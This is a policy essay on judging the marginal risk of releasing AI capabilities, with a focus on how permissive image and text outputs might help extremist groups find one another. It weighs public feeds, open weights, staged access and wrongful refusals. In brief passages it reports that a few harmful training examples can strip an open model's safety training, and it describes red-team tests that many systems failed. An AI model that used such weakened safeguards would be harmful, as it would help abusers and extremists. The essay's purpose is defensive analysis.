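Developers who assess the risk of releasing an AI capability often estimate its marginal effect, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do. The three positions on permissive outputs differ on the size of that effect, so they imply different release rules, though the rules partly overlap.

### Marginal effects and their baselines

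Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out this reasoning for open-weight models in six steps:

1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
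6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the list, found six incomplete, and worked through two risks themselves. At the time, open models added little to automated searches for software weaknesses but helped a lot in making fake sexual images, because anyone could adapt a model to depict a particular person. The first finding is now out of date, since by November 2026 Britain's cyber agency was blaming a rise in attacks partly on cheap open models.

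Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method alone is not enough to decide whether to release a capability, because it does not compare benefits with risks or identify dangers nobody has thought of.

Later work has mostly concerned the baseline against which a new model is compared. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found broad agreement on using marginal risk for open models, but warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases add up unnoticed. If ten successive releases each raise the existing risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each open-weight release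 only against earlier ones, because nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released.

Some companies also allow themselves to relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that this can increase the total risk, partly because some harms grow with the number of users. Harm from coordination among bad actors may well be one of them, if a second permissive product attracts people who would never have used the first.

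### Why effects between users drop out

Evaluators usually apply this reasoning to one user at a time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as "the incremental change in a user's capacity to cause harm" with a model's help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calculates its totals from rates per actor per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does.

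Researchers could measure a tool's marginal effect by comparing whole communities with and without it, but it is much cheaper to give a chatbot to half of 200 volunteers and compare the two halves. That comparison works only if one volunteer's chatbot doesn't affect another volunteer's result. Researchers therefore have good reason to keep the volunteers apart, which prevents the study from measuring such effects.

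Measuring risk by counting the individuals who gain an ability makes sense for biological weapons, where one person's added ability could be catastrophic, but much less sense for a cartoon that shows 50 people there are others like them without giving anyone a new ability.

Some analyses do consider what users pass to one another. Kapoor and colleagues list coordinated groups among the people who make fake sexual images, and note that non-experts can easily use an adapted model once somebody shares it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, go further in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They sort users into four tiers, from ordinary people to organisations with resources like a developer's, and argue that the interaction between tiers matters more than any single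 tier. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everybody else. This accounts for people sharing a tool, but not for people recruiting one another or changing what a group considers acceptable.

### An example with invented numbers

Doubling the number of bad actors who find one another roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs among them. Suppose 100 people use an image generator for hateful purposes. If ten of them find one another, they form 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and if 20 do, they form 190.

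Now suppose 20 of the 100 people have found one another because the generator posts its pictures on a public feed. The developer could refuse slightly more requests, so that ten people give up and 18 of the remaining 90 find one another. Or it could stop displaying the pictures, so that only ten people find one another but all 100 still get what they asked for.

| Invented case | People who get pictures | People who find one another | Possible pairs | Links if everyone only follows one of them |
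|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public feed | 100 | 20 | 190 | 19 |
| Public feed, more refusals | 90 | 18 | 153 | 17 |
| No public feed | 100 | 10 | 45 | 9 |

Closing the feed removes 76% of the possible pairs, while the extra refusals remove about 19%. Closing the feed prevents more harm overall if each pair adds more than about 9% of the harm that one user does alone. The extra refusals would look better if harm were counted per user, because closing the feed stops nobody from getting a picture.

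That conclusion depends on counting every possible pair as a link. If everyone follows one popular member and the others don't talk to each other, the number of links only about doubles when the group grows from ten people to 20. Closing the feed would then be the better choice only if each link did more than 1.25 times as much harm as a lone user. A developer would therefore want to know which users actually talk to each other.

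The example also leaves out that most pairs would never trust each other, and that some would have met on another site anyway. A link between a beginner and an expert probably matters more than one between two beginners. Refused users may look for help instead of giving up. Going from ten people to 20 could have a large effect if the group has a threshold at 15, but may have none if the threshold is 40. A public feed also lets victims, journalists and police see what is happening, and gives ordinary users somewhere to share harmless pictures.

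### What each position would do

Few advocates of the three positions have written rules for AI releases, so the table shows what their arguments imply.

| Choice | Permissive outputs help groups form | Content was never the obstacle | Tools replace groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model may output | Limit hateful material made for sharing | Limit practical help with crime, and leave opinion alone | Argue back instead of refusing |
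| Private or public | Keep outputs private unless the user posts them | Change little | Keep them private, but guide troubled users to other people |
| Publishing weights | Hold back models that make new kinds of material | Publish unless the model adds practical abilities | Take care with companions that nobody can monitor |
| Who goes first | Small audiences, watching for imitation | Experts who test for practical misuse | Adults, with support for vulnerable users |

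Legislators would divide in much the same way. Those persuaded by the first position would regulate how platforms display and spread AI material. Sceptics would fund policing and prevention work with people at risk. Those who expect AI tools to replace groups would set rules for when a company must act on a dangerous private conversation.

### What a model may output

OpenAI, a large developer, publishes rules for how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition of these rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), lists "red-line principles" that rule out using the models to facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence. An edition from early 2025, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, banned sexual content involving minors in every context but allowed erotica and gore in suitable contexts. It also barred models from contributing to violent extremist agendas or directing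 hateful content at protected groups. In practice, ChatGPT still restricted erotica in September 2026, according to A Crítica.

Heath (2026) notes in the GNET article *Closing the Gap* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a brief statement prohibiting terrorist use in their usage policies. These rules would cover a request for a recruitment speech, but they apply less clearly to a picture of a murderer riding a child's bicycle. Czerwinsky and Macdonald write that AI-made extremist content often falls below the thresholds at which moderators and regulators respond.

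A developer worried about groups of bad actors could restrict shareable material more than discussion. Its model would explain a racist argument to a student but decline to turn it into 50 captions. The Future of Free Speech found that many models already lean this way. Sceptics would object that the captions add nothing to the thousands already online.

The positions differ least on private conversations. A model that answers but argues back exposes a lone user to some disagreement and gives them less reason to look for a workaround. ISD's analysts scored such answers as less risky than refusals. None of the positions justifies helping to plan an attack or making sexual images from photographs of real children.

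### Private answers and public feeds

Developers can decide whether an output appears in public without changing what the model will produce. If a picture stays private until the user posts it, fewer strangers learn that others are asking for the same thing. The user can still share it, so this limits lawful expression very little. The surge of requests to Grok suggests, but does not prove, that public display encourages more requests.

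Sceptics who expect little benefit from private defaults should still be able to accept them because they involve so little sacrifice. People who worry about lone users have more reason to hesitate, because private outputs hide a person's decline from friends who might have noticed it, and hide abuse from the people in the pictures. A developer could address part of this problem by telling people when someone has altered their photograph on its service, although it would first have to identify them.

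A company could also restrict public display without ending it. It could allow public posts but remove request counts and leaderboards, or hide the wording of requests so that onlookers cannot copy it. Whether such changes reduce imitation is an open question that a company could test in a few weeks.

### Whether to publish the weights

Publishing a model's weights has benefits. Researchers can inspect the model, hospitals can run it without sending patients' data elsewhere, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. Kapoor and colleagues add that publishing the weights lets more people decide what a model should and shouldn't do, a decision that otherwise rests with a few companies.

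The safeguards are much less durable. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data works better, because users cannot reactivate knowledge the model never had. But this defence suits chemistry better than propaganda, which relies on general abilities. For example, a model uses the same ability to draw a murderer on a bicycle as to draw any other man on one, and filtering could not remove that ability without ruining the model.

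Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well behind them. This makes sense for hacking or biology, but groups can already make crude memes with old models, so the smartest new text model may add almost nothing to their propaganda. A less advanced model that produces a new kind of material could add more. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that open video generators became popular with offenders as soon as they appeared in 2025. When assessing coordination risk, a developer should therefore ask what the model lets people make that they could not make before, as well as how it scores on difficult tests.

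All three positions support cleaning abuse imagery out of the training data before publication, since nobody can clean copies that people have already downloaded.

### Who gets access first

A developer can also release a capability in stages. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, then offered it more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. OpenAI sets access partly by age. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version that avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings.

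Vetted experts can find out whether a model will help with hacking, but they are a poor test of coordination because a small group of security researchers with early access will not form a hateful community. Effects between users appear only when many ordinary people have the tool and can see one another using it. A company could learn more about these effects by turning on public sharing in a few randomly chosen regions and comparing them with the rest, then expanding only if imitation of harmful requests stays low. For an open-weight model, the company could do this only before releasing the weights, while the model runs only on its own service.

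### What release assessments look for

Companies' formal release frameworks focus on far larger harms than a hate group gaining a few hundred extra recruits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the frameworks as covering a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025).

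The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that a minority of developers' frameworks cover child sexual exploitation, and that several developers added sections on harmful manipulation in 2025. Manipulation is the closest category to recruitment, but a model can help sympathisers notice one another without manipulating anybody.

Heath found that none of the main frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats violent extremism as a distinct risk, though some of the companies test for it. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 includes extremism in a benchmark of forbidden content, and Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a scenario for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Heath, who has red-teamed for both companies, wants regular exercises devoted to terrorism and a permanent channel for sharing intelligence about it.

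Independent tests of AI systems are becoming more common. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism gave more than 130 AI systems hundreds of prompts imitating people organising terrorist activity, and 60% of the systems failed. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* (Windeler and Rice) describes another benchmark, still in development, for conversations about violent extremism. Both should help developers find weak models. But each tests what a system tells one user, so a system could pass and still run a feed where extremists meet.

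### Two sets of recommendations

In October 2026, Czerwinsky and Macdonald published recommendations on the VOX-Pol website, based on their comparison of four kinds of extremist. They advise developers to replace the generic category of "violent extremist content" with tests that reflect each movement's language, symbols and habits, and to publish what they tested. They also want AI companies and social media platforms to share warning signs routinely, and researchers and prevention workers to contribute. They suggest building on existing bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and GIFCT, a counter-terrorism group that technology companies support.

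Sharing warning signs between developers and platforms seems the more important proposal for coordination, because a developer can see that someone asked for a picture but usually not who admired it, while a platform can see the audience but not the request. GIFCT (2025) has already mapped extremist threats across types of AI product and matched them with possible countermeasures. Tests for each movement will take constant work because symbols change, and few testers know them well.

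The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) makes the case for safety by design, which means building protections in before release. It calls for a British AI law with four measures:

- compulsory testing before release, to ensure that people cannot adapt a system to make abuse imagery;
- built-in protections that make abuse technically harder;
- strong moderation by developers;
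- the use of trusted lists, including more than three million digital fingerprints of known abuse images, to keep such material out of training data.

Britain has moved to let designated bodies test models for this purpose, but companies have no legal duty to test before release or to share the results. The IWF's argument is strong because remedies applied after release work so badly in this area. The fingerprint lists are also inexpensive to use and don't burden ordinary users.

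Compulsory testing is harder to write into law. If a developer had to prove that nobody could adapt its model, most capable open image generators would probably fail, since users can retrain them. Parliament could instead require a developer to test what a determined offender could do with a given amount of effort, and to show that it had taken reasonable steps. The IWF cites a poll of 2,204 British adults in which more than four in five wanted regulation to make AI safe by design, but the poll doesn't measure how many would accept fewer open models in exchange.

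### What restriction costs

Stricter filters also refuse many people who mean no harm. Suppose a million people a month ask a chatbot for dark stories or jokes, and 1,000 of them want propaganda. A filter that refuses 90% of those 1,000 and mistakenly refuses 2% of everyone else would stop 900 people and turn away 19,980 others. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever harmful users are rare.

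A restriction on extremist recruitment speech also turns away novelists. A story about a young man who joins a violent movement needs a recruiter whose speech would persuade him, and the same speech may persuade real people. A developer can't tell from the text alone whether it is meant for a novel or for recruitment.

Researchers have a similar problem. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that used models without safety filters to simulate how people behave, including their toxic speech. Most closed models would have suppressed that speech, making the simulation wrong.

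Restrictions can also obstruct people who work against extremism. A youth worker who wants to parody a recruitment meme needs a tool that will imitate one. *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI* (Millar, 2026) calls for safeguards that let prevention workers use AI responsibly. Hedayah (2025), a counter-extremism organisation, has studied generative AI as a tool for such work. Verified accounts could help professionals, but they would not help a teenager who wants to answer a racist classmate.

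Adults who want lawful erotica have been waiting for ChatGPT's adult mode since Altman announced it. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to letting people explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions". The delay is partly due to the need to protect children, because the company first has to know who is an adult.

Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. A filter that looks for slurs will catch people describing the abuse they have received. A filter broad enough to catch jihadists' lions and religious chants could also block ordinary devotional posts by Muslims. If such errors mostly affect the minority that the extremists hate, the filter helps the extremists by silencing some of the people they target.

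How much restriction on lawful users is acceptable depends on the material. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to generate realistic sexual images of children, so a strict filter on them wrongs few people. A strict filter is harder to justify for cruel political jokes, because they have many lawful users and the evidence that AI-made ones bring in recruits is weak. Changing how outputs appear in public often burdens lawful users less than refusing to produce them.

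### What a developer could measure

Before releasing a capability, a developer could test several effects that ordinary evaluations omit.

- **New material.** Specialists in each movement could judge whether the tool makes something shareable that existing tools cannot, counting any version that a determined user could produce by retraining it.
- **Referrals.** Testers could record how often long conversations lead a user towards an extremist group, as ISD's analysts did, and how often they lead him towards someone who might help.
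- **Discovery.** Researchers could give some groups of volunteers a public feed and others private outputs, then see how many fans of an obscure, harmless hobby find one another.
- **Perceived support.** An experiment could check whether labelled AI posts change how common people think a prejudice is.
- **Wrongful refusals.** Novelists, researchers, prevention workers and members of minorities could submit real requests and report which ones the model rejects.

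After release, the company would have much better data, because it could observe real users.

- **Imitation.** It could compare how often people make a harmful request after seeing someone else's and after not seeing one.
- **Contact.** It could count how many people who make such requests later reply to or follow one another, and whether they form pairs or gather around a few accounts.
- **Responses to refusal.** It could estimate how many refused users give up, rephrase the request or leave.
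- **Movement elsewhere.** With a platform's help, it could check whether users follow links from AI-made posts to closed groups.

Before it sees the data, the company should choose its baseline and decide which results would delay or reverse the release. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away whatever it finds.

Measuring contact requires tracking who talks to whom, and GNET (2025) lists balancing security and surveillance against privacy and civil rights among the difficulties of responding to extremists' use of AI. Most of these measures would need only totals, which an outside auditor could calculate without giving the company or the police a list of names.

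Developers of open-weight models will see far less. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect signs, such as misuse of similar hosted models and the altered versions that people publish. These would reveal a popular model adapted for abuse imagery, but not a private group sharing its own copy.
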